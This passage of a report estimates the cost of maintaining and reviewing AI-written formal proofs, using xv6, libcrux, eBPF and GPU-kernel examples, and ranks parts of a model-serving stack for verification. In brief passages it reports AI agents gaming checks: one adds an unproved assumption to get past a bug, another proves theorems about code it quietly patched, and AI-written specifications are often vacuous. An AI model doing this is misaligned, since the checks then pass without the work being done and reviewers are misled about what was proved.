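The 12.2-hour update, which accounts for 31% of the total, came from a change that added a check to the C code. Both the specification and the addresses had to change, and most of the kernel's functions moved at the same time.

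Such cases raised the mean update time to 95 minutes, nearly three times the median. The 25 updates cost about $4,100, or $165 each, assuming the project's average of $48 of tokens per hour and five minutes of a researcher's time for each prompt. An update with the median time and number of prompts would cost about $56, so multiplying that figure by the number of updates would underestimate the total by two thirds.

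Changes to the hardware model also required repairs. The researchers updated the official RISC-V processor model three times, which took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of agent time. The longest update fixed an error in how the model recorded whether a program had used a page. Processors keep this record in the page table, and the model let one core write it after another core had deleted the page's entry, which restored the deleted entry. The fix required revising the page-table proofs, and the new version of the model also included other changes.

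These three updates don't include changes to the parts of the model that the researchers wrote themselves. One such change came after tests against an emulator showed that a disk can carry out requests out of order, so the driver's invariant and proofs had to change too. Another was the move to a more realistic model of shared memory, which stalled one agent for about two days.

### Why xv6 may understate the cost

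xv6 is a small teaching kernel whose features hardly changed during the project. Apart from bug fixes, the main addition was a simple sandbox. The 26 updates therefore consist mostly of relocations and local edits. A commercial service gains features every month, and some of them will break invariants, as reply capabilities did in seL4.

The 1.8% also leaves out most of the work on specifications, which the researchers did as part of development. They found that agents write new specifications and proofs with little supervision but need careful prompting to revise old ones, and maintenance consists largely of such revisions. An agent asked to adopt a new design tended to reinvent existing parts or return to the old design, which it could still see in the repository.

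The agents also worked under the two people who designed the proof and had 238 files of design notes to consult. A company that returns to a proof after a year with different staff will probably need more prompts per update.

The xv6 example overstates the cost in one respect, because a proof about source code would have avoided the relocations. But that proof would have required trusting the compiler.

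Evidence from other projects also suggests that agents handle mechanical repairs more easily than changed invariants. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examines proofs that fail after someone restructures a program without changing its behaviour. Editing one name, usually on a single line, repaired 109 of the 139 failures that fitted a fixed template. Such repairs hardly need an AI model, but the result doesn't cover failures that don't fit the template.

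CertiGC is a verified garbage collector that sorts objects by age and can clean up young objects quickly if no old object points to a young one. The original proof relied on there being no such pointers, but letting programs modify existing objects made them possible. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI agent helped repair the proofs, and calls the process supervised maintenance rather than autonomous proof.

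### Estimating a year of maintenance

The simplest estimate of yearly maintenance is the number of changes in a year multiplied by the mean cost of a change:

*M* = *N* × *c*

Estimating from past changes works only if they are a fair sample of future ones. Because costs differ so much between kinds of change, it is safer to estimate each kind separately and add up the results.

The example below assumes that a component about the size of xv6 changes 100 times a year and that each routine change costs the xv6 average. No published figures show what the other two kinds of change cost when agents do the work, so the table uses a tenth of what seL4's developers spent on them, because the xv6 proof cost roughly a tenth as much per line as the seL4 kernel proofs.

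| Kind of change | Number a year | Cost each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation or local edit | 95 | $165 | $15,700 |
| Small new feature | 4 | $580 | $2,300 |
| Changed invariant | 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | 100 | | $48,000 |

The one change to an invariant costs more than the other 99 changes together. Two such changes in a year would raise the total to $78,000, and a year with none would lower it to $18,000. An estimator should therefore put more effort into asking developers which planned features will alter data that many functions share than into counting merges.

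Verifying xv6 cost $201,000 to $285,000 in full, so $48,000 a year for maintenance would be 17% to 24% of the original cost. After about five years, the company would have spent as much on maintenance as on the original proof.

The estimate also needs an allowance for repairs that agents can't finish. On benchmarks of software proofs, the agent in *ProofCoder* (2026) raised the success rate from 47% to 60% and roughly halved the AI cost. Repairing proofs may be easier than writing them from scratch, as those tasks require, but at that success rate people would still have to deal with the remaining 40%. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark for repairing proofs about concurrent programs, has a rule worth copying: the agent may change the proof but not the code or the specification.

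### Proving every merge or every release

A team can repair its proofs whenever someone merges a change, or wait until the next release. Waiting saves money on routine changes, because the proofs for a function that changes ten times between releases need only one repair. If the component in the example had 12 releases a year, and repairing a month's routine changes together cost no more than repairing one, the routine work would fall from $15,700 to about $2,000. This is the most the team could save by waiting, and it would cut the total by 29%. The changed invariant would still cost $30,000.

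Postponing proof repairs also has drawbacks. A failed proof may point to a bug, and the developer who introduced the bug will find it more easily on the same day than a month later. If several changes have accumulated, someone also has to work out which one broke the proof. If a repair turns out to be difficult just before a release, the company has to either delay the release or ship unproved code.

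If a team finishes a full proof check on each change before accepting the next, checking speed limits how many changes it can merge. A full check of the Rocq version of the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes, which allows at most 17 merges a day. The Lean version checks about five times as fast and would allow nearly 90. The delay matters more than the cost of machine time, which is less than two dollars a check at the price assumed earlier.

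A mixture makes sense for most teams. Fast automatic proofs, such as Amazon's memory-safety checks, can block a merge until they pass. Slower proofs of functional correctness can run after each merge and alert the developers to failures, with repairs due before the release. Changes that alter an invariant are better proved before they merge, because other developers will soon build on them.

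## Costs that cheaper proofs do not remove

Even if agents wrote and repaired every proof for free, a company would still have to decide what its software must do, describe the machine it runs on, test the code outside the proof and wait for the checker. These costs depend more on the time of people who know the system than on the price of tokens.

### What xv6's theorem rests on

Rocq can list every definition that a theorem's statement relies on. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports 630 such definitions for the xv6 theorem about typing `echo hello world`. An error in any of them could make the theorem mean something other than what was intended, even if the proof is valid.

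| What the definitions describe | Lines |
|---|---|
| How cores share memory, and what happens when the power fails | 1,202 |
| The console port, interrupt controller and disk | 1,797 |
| What the console may show | 1,591 |
| The initial disk image | 37 |
| Total | 4,627 |
| RISC-V International's processor model, in addition | 21,212 |

The 4,627 lines are only 0.3% of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but they are 70% as long as the kernel. With the processor model included, the trusted text is nearly four times as long as the kernel. Any RISC-V project can use the existing processor model, so a company would normally concentrate on the rest of the trusted text.

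The list would be much longer if the researchers had not proved a theorem covering the whole system. The project also contains about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions, but nobody has to review those to trust the result, because the proof of the overall theorem would fail if one of them were too weak or conflicted with another. A project that verifies functions one at a time has no such theorem, so someone has to review every function's specification.

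AI can write many of the specifications for individual functions. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% precision and 89% recall on 50 programs from real C projects, and the tool used its own specifications to prove 604 of 811 verification targets. But those targets came from existing benchmarks, so someone had already decided what to prove.

### Testing the model and waiting for the checker

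A proof about hardware applies to the real machine only as far as its model of the hardware is accurate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model with 77 short assembly programs, which they ran on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design. For every result they observed, they needed a Rocq proof that the model can also produce it. When several cores race to use the same memory, the result varies from run to run, and each different result needs its own proof with an exact order of events that leads to it.

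The tests exposed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, such as a register that reports an optional feature the model lacks. Others concerned device features that xv6 doesn't use. The serious ones were machine behaviors that the theorem had left out, and they led to the new disk and shared-memory models.

The processor model's cache of page-table entries has exactly 64 slots, and each page can use only one of them. The emulator kept an entry that the model would have discarded, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover what the emulator did. The disk and console tests ran only on the emulator, because the board and the simulated processor have different devices.

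An emulator can also hide faults in the code. Under the RISC-V standard, a processor starts in a mode where the kernel must record which memory pages programs have used. xv6 worked on the emulator, which starts in a mode where the hardware does this, but it would have failed on hardware that follows the standard. The researchers found the fault because their proof followed the standard. The budget for a commercial server should therefore include the machines to test on.

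The tools that translate a processor model need checking too. When an agent moved the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean, it found that the Lean version of the model evaluated both halves of every "A and B", even when A was false. Evaluating B can change the machine's state, so the Lean version described a slightly different processor.

Checking time is the last of these costs. A full build of xv6 takes 81 minutes: 56 for the proofs, 17 for listing the axioms behind the main theorem, 6 for the conformance tests, and 2 for the processor model and the programs' bytes. Nearly a third of the build time therefore goes to the trusted parts. A team could list the axioms once a night instead of on every change, but it might then notice an added assumption a day late. The researchers say that waiting for the checker also took up a substantial part of the agents' 2,153 running hours.

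### Faults next to the proof

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing the compressor's output gives back the original data, for any input under a gigabyte. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy that theorem, but the agents also proved properties of the compression format.

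kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. Sixteen fuzzers ran 106 million tests in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

They did find an overflow in Lean's runtime, the code beneath every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory. When *n* was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program could write far past the end of a tiny buffer. A 156-byte file could trigger this. The faulty `append` function has the same kind of mistake, but the runtime's was in code that the proof assumed to be correct.

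The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip through its archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader took a size from the file without checking it and tried to allocate several exabytes of memory.

A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, concerns both faults in code that a proof does not cover and how a supplier describes them. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on different machines. On processors without built-in instructions for the SHA-3 hash function, it used unverified fallback code that passed the wrong arguments.

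In February 2026, the security company Symbolic Software reported four more defects in libraries from Cryspen, the company behind libcrux. One was a 32-bit message counter that would restart at zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse values that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read the messages. Another was a missing check that the published standard explicitly requires. Symbolic Software also complained that Cryspen had fixed the November fault without announcing it, while marketing the library as formally verified, and called such marketing "verification theater".

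In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that the faults were in unverified code and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan, who helped write HACL\*, also drew on nine years of experience with it. The library's developers twice found errors in their specifications and had to change code and proofs. More often, users found faults in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different platforms. Those lines are about 1% as long as the code generated from verified sources.

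Later findings cast doubt on the claim about verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities, four of them in the verified part, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the count to 16, including wrong specifications and unsound axioms. Unsound axioms can make a false statement provable. All of these counts come from one critic, since Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software. On the complaint about disclosure, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

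Both companies have commercial interests, but they agree that verified libraries still need review and testing. A budget for a verified library should include tests of the unverified code on every platform the buyer uses.

### Proofs that establish too little

A proof can be valid and still barely constrain the code. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when an AI model writes both the program and its specification. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises in Dafny, following another team's published method.

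Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions to the best-known set of exercises. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, the part of a specification that defines what a function must return. For these, Dafny checked only basic properties, such as that each function finishes. Only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that used a definition from the problem's separate specification, and that share was below 3% on two other sets.

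The measure is rough. It misses a useful postcondition written directly into the code, and it counts an empty definition as long as it has a name. The example prompt in the published method also contains no postcondition, which partly explains the result.

The team's system rejects any proof without such a link, but some fully verified solutions still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on one set of Rust exercises and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

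Checking the specifications directly gave a worse result. On the second set, 1,316 solutions were both verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) had specifications that also passed checks such as accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. These are short exercises without a human reviewer, so the rates may not apply to a project like xv6. But xv6's crash-safety theorem was also empty for a while.

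Impossible assumptions can also make a proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI tool had to formalize the deliberately wrong claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong answer became provable.

Finding weak proofs takes repeated reviews. In the project to formalize CPython, Andrews and Zhang first asked their agents to prove at least one thing about every function. Fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review then passed. One typical theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The ten files with a published history took two to nine rounds of review. In one file, reviewers accepted none of 142 functions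 in the first round and 135 by the fifth.

Specifications taken from existing tests can be narrow too. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 of the 123 libraries with no-crash proofs and found that the fuzz tests use 22% of each library's functions on average.

In their example, a library limits each read from a stream to the stream's total length instead of the length still unread. On a 64-byte stream, two reads of 40 bytes run 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test misses the bug because it reads only once, the same weakness as in a test that calls `append` only once.

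Lim and colleagues had agents write broader tests that turn their input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. These tests use 89% of the functions on average. The researchers approved them after only light inspection and published them as open challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length and everything the library stores between calls.

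OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, were left out of the test because nobody could properly review one that large. If each contract took 15 minutes to review, the contracts for 2,000 OpenSSL functions would take 500 hours and cost about $85,000 at the assumed labour rate. That is more than a third of the $220,000 estimate for verifying the whole library.

### Bugs found along the way

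A narrow theorem can still be worth paying for because, as Tolmach and Klaus argue, writing a formal statement forces someone to settle cases that the code leaves unclear.

In xv6, calling `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot as killed, so some later program would have died as soon as it started. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but the researchers noticed it because it made the specification of `kill` look odd. Lim and colleagues found new bugs without proving anything, by running their broader tests as ordinary fuzz tests.

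### Checks a buyer can run

A buyer can check much of this without reading the proof. The supplier should provide the axioms the proof depends on, the definitions behind the main theorem and a list of the code the proof does not cover. The xv6 proof depends on three axioms, a standard one from logic and two about how the processor model handles memory reservations. The supplier should be able to explain every item, since one of the xv6 agents added an unproved assumption to get past a bug.

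The list of code that the proofs do not cover matters just as much. According to flyingpenguin, 58.4% of libcrux's deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs, and that figure is more useful to a buyer than the word "verified". The buyer should also confirm that the verified program is the one it will run. In the 123-library project, Lim and colleagues report that Claude patched a library whenever it found a bug and then proved the theorem for the patched version.

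*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mechanical test for contradictory assumptions. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The project added this test after a formal statement with contradictory assumptions passed a review that checked whether it matched the original. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces such checks to 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now run them as standard. Running the program also helps. The xv6 theorem would hold for a kernel that printed nothing, but anyone can start xv6 in an emulator and see the expected text.

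The most informative test is to break the code on purpose. Andrews and Zhang's reviewers ask whether a broken version of the function could also pass each proof. The table applies this question to `append`, using the corrected check.

| Deliberate change | No crash, for one call on an empty 100-byte buffer | Memory safety, for any permitted call | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the faulty check | Still provable | Proof fails | Proof fails |
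| Refuse every text | Still provable | Still provable | Proof fails |
| Leave out the final zero byte | Still provable | Still provable | Proof fails |

Checking each change takes one run with an automated verifier. It is harder when the proof is about compiled code, as with xv6, because almost any edit, even a harmless one, breaks the proof. The buyer then has to ask an agent to repair the proof without changing the specification, and treat a successful repair as a warning. With a two-hour limit on each attempt, 20 changes would cost up to about $1,900 in tokens at the xv6 project's average rate.

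Someone who wrote neither the code nor the specification should then read the main theorem and its definitions. AI reviewers can do a first pass, but in a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI had written for Verus. If a person reads 50 to 100 lines an hour, xv6's 4,627 lines would take 46 to 93 hours and cost $8,000 to $16,000. Two independent reviewers would cost up to $32,000, about a sixth of the lower estimate for the whole xv6 project. Each reviewer should write down what the software has to do before reading the formal version, so that missing requirements are easier to spot.

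## Choosing which parts of AI infrastructure to verify

A company must pay for reviews, hardware tests and proof repairs for each component it verifies, so few companies could afford to verify a whole model-serving stack. What to verify first depends on what the proofs are for. AI safety researchers disagree about that, partly because some want proofs about AI systems themselves and others want proofs only about the software that runs them.

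### Proofs about AI systems and proofs about their servers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, that an AI system should come with a proof that its effects on the world stay acceptable. The proof needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), published by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, supports a similar approach.

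Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that proofs can reach so far into the physical world. Structural engineers model physical forces to estimate tolerances, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues hope for formal guarantees. Proving that an AI system recommends safe drug doses would require a model that predicts how any patient's body responds and a specification that defines harm. The proof could pass the checker even if either were wrong.

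In a reply to Dickson's post, a supporter of provably safe systems argues that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified, because AI will soon be far better at mathematics and attackers will be far stronger. Better mathematics would address doubts about how much labour proofs take, but it wouldn't supply an accurate model of a patient.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proofs about a trained model's weights a nonstarter, citing work on toy networks in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, doubling the width makes a proof take nearly eight times as much computation. The post recommends using proofs to harden infrastructure instead.

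Dickson's objection is much weaker for infrastructure. A processor can have an exact formal description, as RISC-V does, and a rule such as "no program in the sandbox can write to a file outside it" can be stated without a theory of human welfare. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The agenda covers both human attackers and models that develop goals of their own and work against their developers. Proofs about the servers would leave such a model fewer faults to exploit, even if nobody can prove anything about the model itself. The ranking is based only on importance, so it doesn't show whether a proof is worth its cost.

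Some people want to verify much further down the stack. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls for verified compilers for every programming language and formal descriptions of compiled code on any chip, but doesn't claim that proofs solve AI safety in general. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who used consumer AI subscriptions to build a stack from an application down to a chip design in five weeks, with the strength of verification varying from layer to layer. That project started from nothing, while most AI companies already have software they can't easily throw away.

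Existing software is hard to verify because its requirements are scattered through emails, bug reports and the memories of its users. According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an AI agent told to write a verified replacement would miss many of them. In the comments, Adam Chlipala, a professor who works on verified software, replied that this would matter less in the long run, because AI could redesign larger systems around simpler goals. Companies can already follow another commenter's suggestion to put the boundary of the proof where the specification is short. The commenter argued that specifying all of Linux may be impossible, but specifying a sandbox that runs on it is easy. Even with a good boundary, people still have to check the specification and the hardware model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls such gaps a substantial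 difficulty.

### What else the money could buy

Rewriting C code in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes a large class of faults without any proof. In safe Rust, the faulty `append` function would stop the program when it first tried to write past the end of the buffer. An attacker could crash the server this way but couldn't overwrite its memory. Rust doesn't prevent a function from giving the wrong customer access to a file, because that is a mistake in the access rules rather than in the use of memory.

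Fuzzing is the other main alternative to verification. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes working mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then switching to fuzzing because proofs did not scale. Fuzzing found bugs in programs of millions of lines, and developers fixed them. But Donaldson thinks AI models became far better at writing proofs in late 2025, and has joined Keystone, an ARIA-funded project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build verified infrastructure for serving language models.

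Whether finding bugs is enough depends on how many remain. Suppose a program has ten exploitable faults, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one. The attacker then finds at least one 97% of the time. Removing five of the faults lowers that to 83%, and removing nine lowers it to 30%, so most of the benefit comes when nearly every fault is gone. A team can remove nearly every fault from a small component that rarely changes, and a proof is the best way to show that it has. It may never do so in a million-line program that gains new faults every week. Bug-hunting and rewriting still make such a program harder to attack, but the protection should come from a smaller component around it.

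### Scoring the components

A company can turn these considerations into a selection procedure with four steps:

1. Look for a verified replacement. If one meets the need, adopt it and pay only for integration.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest piece of the component that protects what matters, and state its required property in a sentence or two.
3. Score that piece with the table below.
4. Multiply the harm score by the sum of the other three. Drop any piece whose specification scores 0, because there is nothing to prove.

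| Criterion | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it fails | 1: delays or outages | 2: silently wrong answers, or one step in a longer attack | 3: a single fault can expose weights or another customer's data |
| Size | 0: over 100,000 lines | 1: 10,000 to 100,000 lines | 2: under 10,000 lines |
| Stability of the specification | 0: nobody can write one | 1: it changes with the product, or leaves out something important | 2: short, and the same for years |
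| Change rate | 0: every month | 1: a few times a year | 2: once a year or less |

Harm multiplies the other terms because verifying a harmless component wastes money even when the proof is easy. The change rate counts only changes to data that many functions share, since one such change can cost more in proof repairs than a year of routine edits. The highest possible priority is 18.

The scores below are estimates for a company that serves models to many customers, known as tenants, on shared machines.

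| Component | Piece to verify | Harm | Size | Specification | Change | Priority | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Standard algorithms | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | Adopt a verified library |
| Model-weight storage | Release of the decryption key; limit on outgoing data | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | Verify |
| Isolation between tenants | Layer that controls access to memory | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 | Adopt a verified layer if it covers the GPUs; otherwise verify |
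| Access control | Engine that applies the rules | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 | Verify |
| Request scheduler | Code that returns each answer to its sender | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | Separate it from the rest, then verify |
| Tensor compiler | The most-used GPU programs it produces | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Check the output; don't verify the compiler |
| GPU driver | The whole driver | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropped | Contain it |

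A one-point disagreement on a single rating could raise access control from 12 to 15 or lower isolation from 15 to 12, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. The company's own engineers should score the components independently and then discuss the largest differences, which often show that they disagree about where the boundary lies.

### Weights and access control

A storage system for model weights is large, but verification can focus on the code that releases the decryption key, because stolen weights are useless to a thief who can't decrypt them. The proof should show that this code releases the key only to approved machines. Those machines hold the weights unencrypted while the model is running, so the proof doesn't protect the weights during that time.

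A verified limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights, and its specification is a single number. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 3.5 gigabytes a day. If a verified gate enforces that limit, an attacker who controls the server needs 289 days to send out a one-terabyte model. But an attacker who controls 100 such servers could send a different part from each and finish in three days, so the limit works best for small deployments.

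RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes small, separate facilities for running models that foreign intelligence services might try to steal. The design uses strict partitions, formal methods and data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction. RAND recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response, and says companies can build them with proven technology.

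An access control engine can stay much the same for years while administrators edit its rules every day. Even a verified engine will apply a mistaken rule, so someone has to check the rules too, for example by proving that no rule lets an outside contractor read the weights.

Amazon's verified authorization engine also shows why the change rate should score below the maximum. Donaldson reports that its proofs became more brittle as the code grew, until they delayed deployments. In tools that rely on solvers, renaming a variable or reordering statements can make a proof fail even when the program's behavior stays the same.

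### Isolation and the checking of eBPF programs

A company that rents servers with a verified isolation layer, or builds on the seL4 kernel, can start from an existing proof. The remaining work is in the parts the proof leaves out, such as the PCI connections to GPUs in Amazon's case.

Many companies also isolate tenants with Linux features, including eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the Linux kernel. Cloud networking tools use these programs to control traffic. A bad program could take over the machine, so the kernel analyses each one before loading it.

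The analysis often rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes some data into an 800-byte buffer and then writes more into the remaining space. If the first write takes *n* bytes, the second starts at *n* and takes at most 800 − *n*, so it always ends by byte 800. The kernel, however, tracks the start and the length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

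A research extension called BCF lets the program's owner supply a proof that the write is safe, and the kernel checks the proof. Finding the proof may take a large solver, but the kernel has to trust only the checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker while formalizing it. The checker accepted two kinds of proof step without checking them. Another bug was in a rule for comparing products, which says, roughly, that if *a* is positive, then *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a* exactly when *y* is less than *x*. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but with 8-bit signed numbers, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. From this false statement, the researchers built a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any claim. An attacker could have used it to load a program that fails the kernel's safety check.

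Their replacement, Keel, is proved to accept only valid proofs, make no memory errors and finish in time proportional to the size of its input. It is also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Fuzzing still revealed an unsound rule that the formalization had not. Users also have to trust the C compiler and the unverified kernel code that works out what must be proved about each program.

A proof checker is an ideal candidate under the selection procedure. It is small, a public standard defines the arithmetic it has to follow, and a single fault can expose the whole machine. General-purpose proof tools need the same scrutiny. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that an AI model found confirmed soundness bugs in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. A soundness bug can make a proof tool accept a false statement.

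### The request scheduler

The scheduler decides which users' requests run together on a GPU and in what order. Engineers keep changing this policy to make the service faster, and nobody has a lasting specification of a good policy, so testing suits it better than verification. A mistake in the policy usually causes delays.

Showing one user's data to another is a serious failure. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The property that prevents such mix-ups is simply that each answer goes only to the user whose request produced it. Proving this for the whole scheduler would mean repairing the proof whenever the scheduling policy changed. If one small module attaches an owner to each request and checks the owner before sending anything back, the rest of the scheduler can change without breaking the proof.

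### GPU programs, tensor compilers and drivers

Tensor compilers turn a model's mathematical operations into GPU kernels, which are functions that thousands of threads run at once (unrelated to operating-system kernels). For NVIDIA chips, most compilers first produce code in a low-level language called PTX. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) describes PTX precisely enough to prove facts about such code.

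The hard part is that threads affect one another through shared memory. Koska and colleagues first let every read return any value, then exclude the outcomes that NVIDIA's memory rules forbid. In one of their examples, two threads each add 1 to a counter and use the old value to choose a job. The rules guarantee that one thread gets 0 and the other gets 1, in either order, so each job runs exactly once.

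AI agents helped write the proofs, which cover matrix multiplication, the attention step of a language model, and a small mixture-of-experts layer that sends different inputs to different parts of the model.

| Matrix multiplication | Instructions | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 42 | 1,923 | 46 |
| Version for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, with overlapping copies and calculations | 98 | 16,973 | 173 |
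| All the GPU kernels in the project | 454 | 34,034 | 75 |

The optimized version of matrix multiplication needed nearly nine times as much proof as the simple one. Companies use optimized versions, so an estimate based on simple examples would be far too low.

The theorems also treat numbers as exact. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, and a long sum can accumulate large errors this way, but the proofs would still hold. Koska and colleagues wrote the GPU code by hand instead of taking it from a compiler. They assume that NVIDIA's compiler translates PTX correctly and that the code never does anything PTX leaves undefined. They don't prove that a program finishes, and their model doesn't cover several GPUs working together.

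*LARK* (2026), which uses Lean to check GPU code written by AI, has similar limits. It tests floating-point behaviour instead of proving it correct, and it rejects code with the asynchronous operations that the Hopper version relies on. Because of these limits, tensor code has only a middle score for specification in the table.

A compiler changes too often to be worth verifying as a whole. Checking its output is cheaper, and the specification can be a simple version of the same calculation. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved a faster version of a C arithmetic library equivalent to the original. For whole models, *TorchLean* (2026) gives neural-network programs a formal meaning in Lean, and Koska and colleagues suggest using it as the specification so that people don't have to write and review one by hand. A company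 could start by verifying the few GPU programs that do most of its arithmetic, and test the rest.

GPU drivers meet only the harm criterion. They are large, they change with each generation of chips, and outsiders can't write a full specification because NVIDIA hasn't fully documented even the machine code its GPUs run. Containing the driver is more practical than verifying it. If the driver runs inside one tenant's virtual machine, a driver fault should affect only that tenant, as long as the GPU can't reach anyone else's memory. Servers have a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that restricts which memory a device can access. The code that configures the IOMMU is much smaller than the driver and belongs in the verified isolation layer.

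## A worked budget for a model-serving stack

A company may have to do its own verification of two high-scoring parts of the serving stack, the layer that keeps tenants apart and the engine that applies access rules. A three-year budget for either part needs the size of the code, its rate of change and a price for each kind of work. Pricing the whole stack the same way shows how much a company saves by verifying only selected parts.

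### How large the software is and how often it changes

| Component | Lines of code | Changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2 | 32.4 million | About 80,000 |
| NVIDIA's open GPU kernel modules, driver 555 | 1.17 million | Not public |
| PyTorch, which runs the model's arithmetic | 2.5 million, about 0.9 million of them native code | 17,000 |
| vLLM, which schedules and serves requests | 500,000 (assumed) | 23,000 |
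| TLS library | 500,000 (assumed) | Not counted |
| SeKVM's verified core, a small isolation layer | 3,800 | 100 (assumed) |

The Linux figure comes from *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, for which the blogger sk ran four line counters on the same copy of the source. The 43 million in the title includes comments, blank lines and documentation, so multiplying it by a cost per line would overstate the total by about a third. Of those lines, 32.4 million are code, and a given server never runs much of that code. AMD's graphics driver, for example, takes up about 6.35 million lines, including comments, and a server with NVIDIA chips doesn't need it.

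Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, contained 14,344 changes (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*), close to the 14,639 in Linux 6.16, released in July 2025 (Corbet 2025, *Some 6.16 development statistics*). Three versions came out in the 196 days after the July release, a pace of about 80,000 changes a year.

NVIDIA publishes its kernel modules as one snapshot per driver release, so outsiders can't count the changes behind each one. By the Linux distribution Debian's line counts, the modules have 11% more code in driver 555 than in driver 535. Even maintenance updates change many files. One update to driver 535 changed 94, according to Debian's comparison of the two versions, and the next changed 57. The line counts leave out NVIDIA's firmware and other driver components, which the modules also need.

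The figure of 2.5 million lines for PyTorch is Debian's count for version 2.9.1, and more than half of those lines are Python. OpenNN, a competing project, counts 920,576 lines of native code in PyTorch 2.12 on its page *Source lines of code*. OpenNN benefits if PyTorch looks large, but it states its method, and Debian's count of native code is similar. The rate of 17,009 commits a year comes from ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, and is consistent with the project's own announcements. PyTorch (2026) reported 2,995 commits in its September release, and other recent releases range from 2,926 for PyTorch 2.12 to 4,160 for PyTorch 2.10.

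vLLM is much smaller than Linux but changes faster for its size. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports 1,918 merged commits in June 2026, or 64 a day.

### The formula

The three-year budget *B* adds four items:

*B* = *L* × *p* + *M* + *R* + 3 × *N* × *c*

- *L* is the number of lines to verify and *p* the cost of proving one line.
- *M* is the cost of models and specifications that *p* doesn't already include.
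- *R* is the cost of independent review.
- *N* is the number of changes a year and *c* the average cost of repairing the proofs after one.

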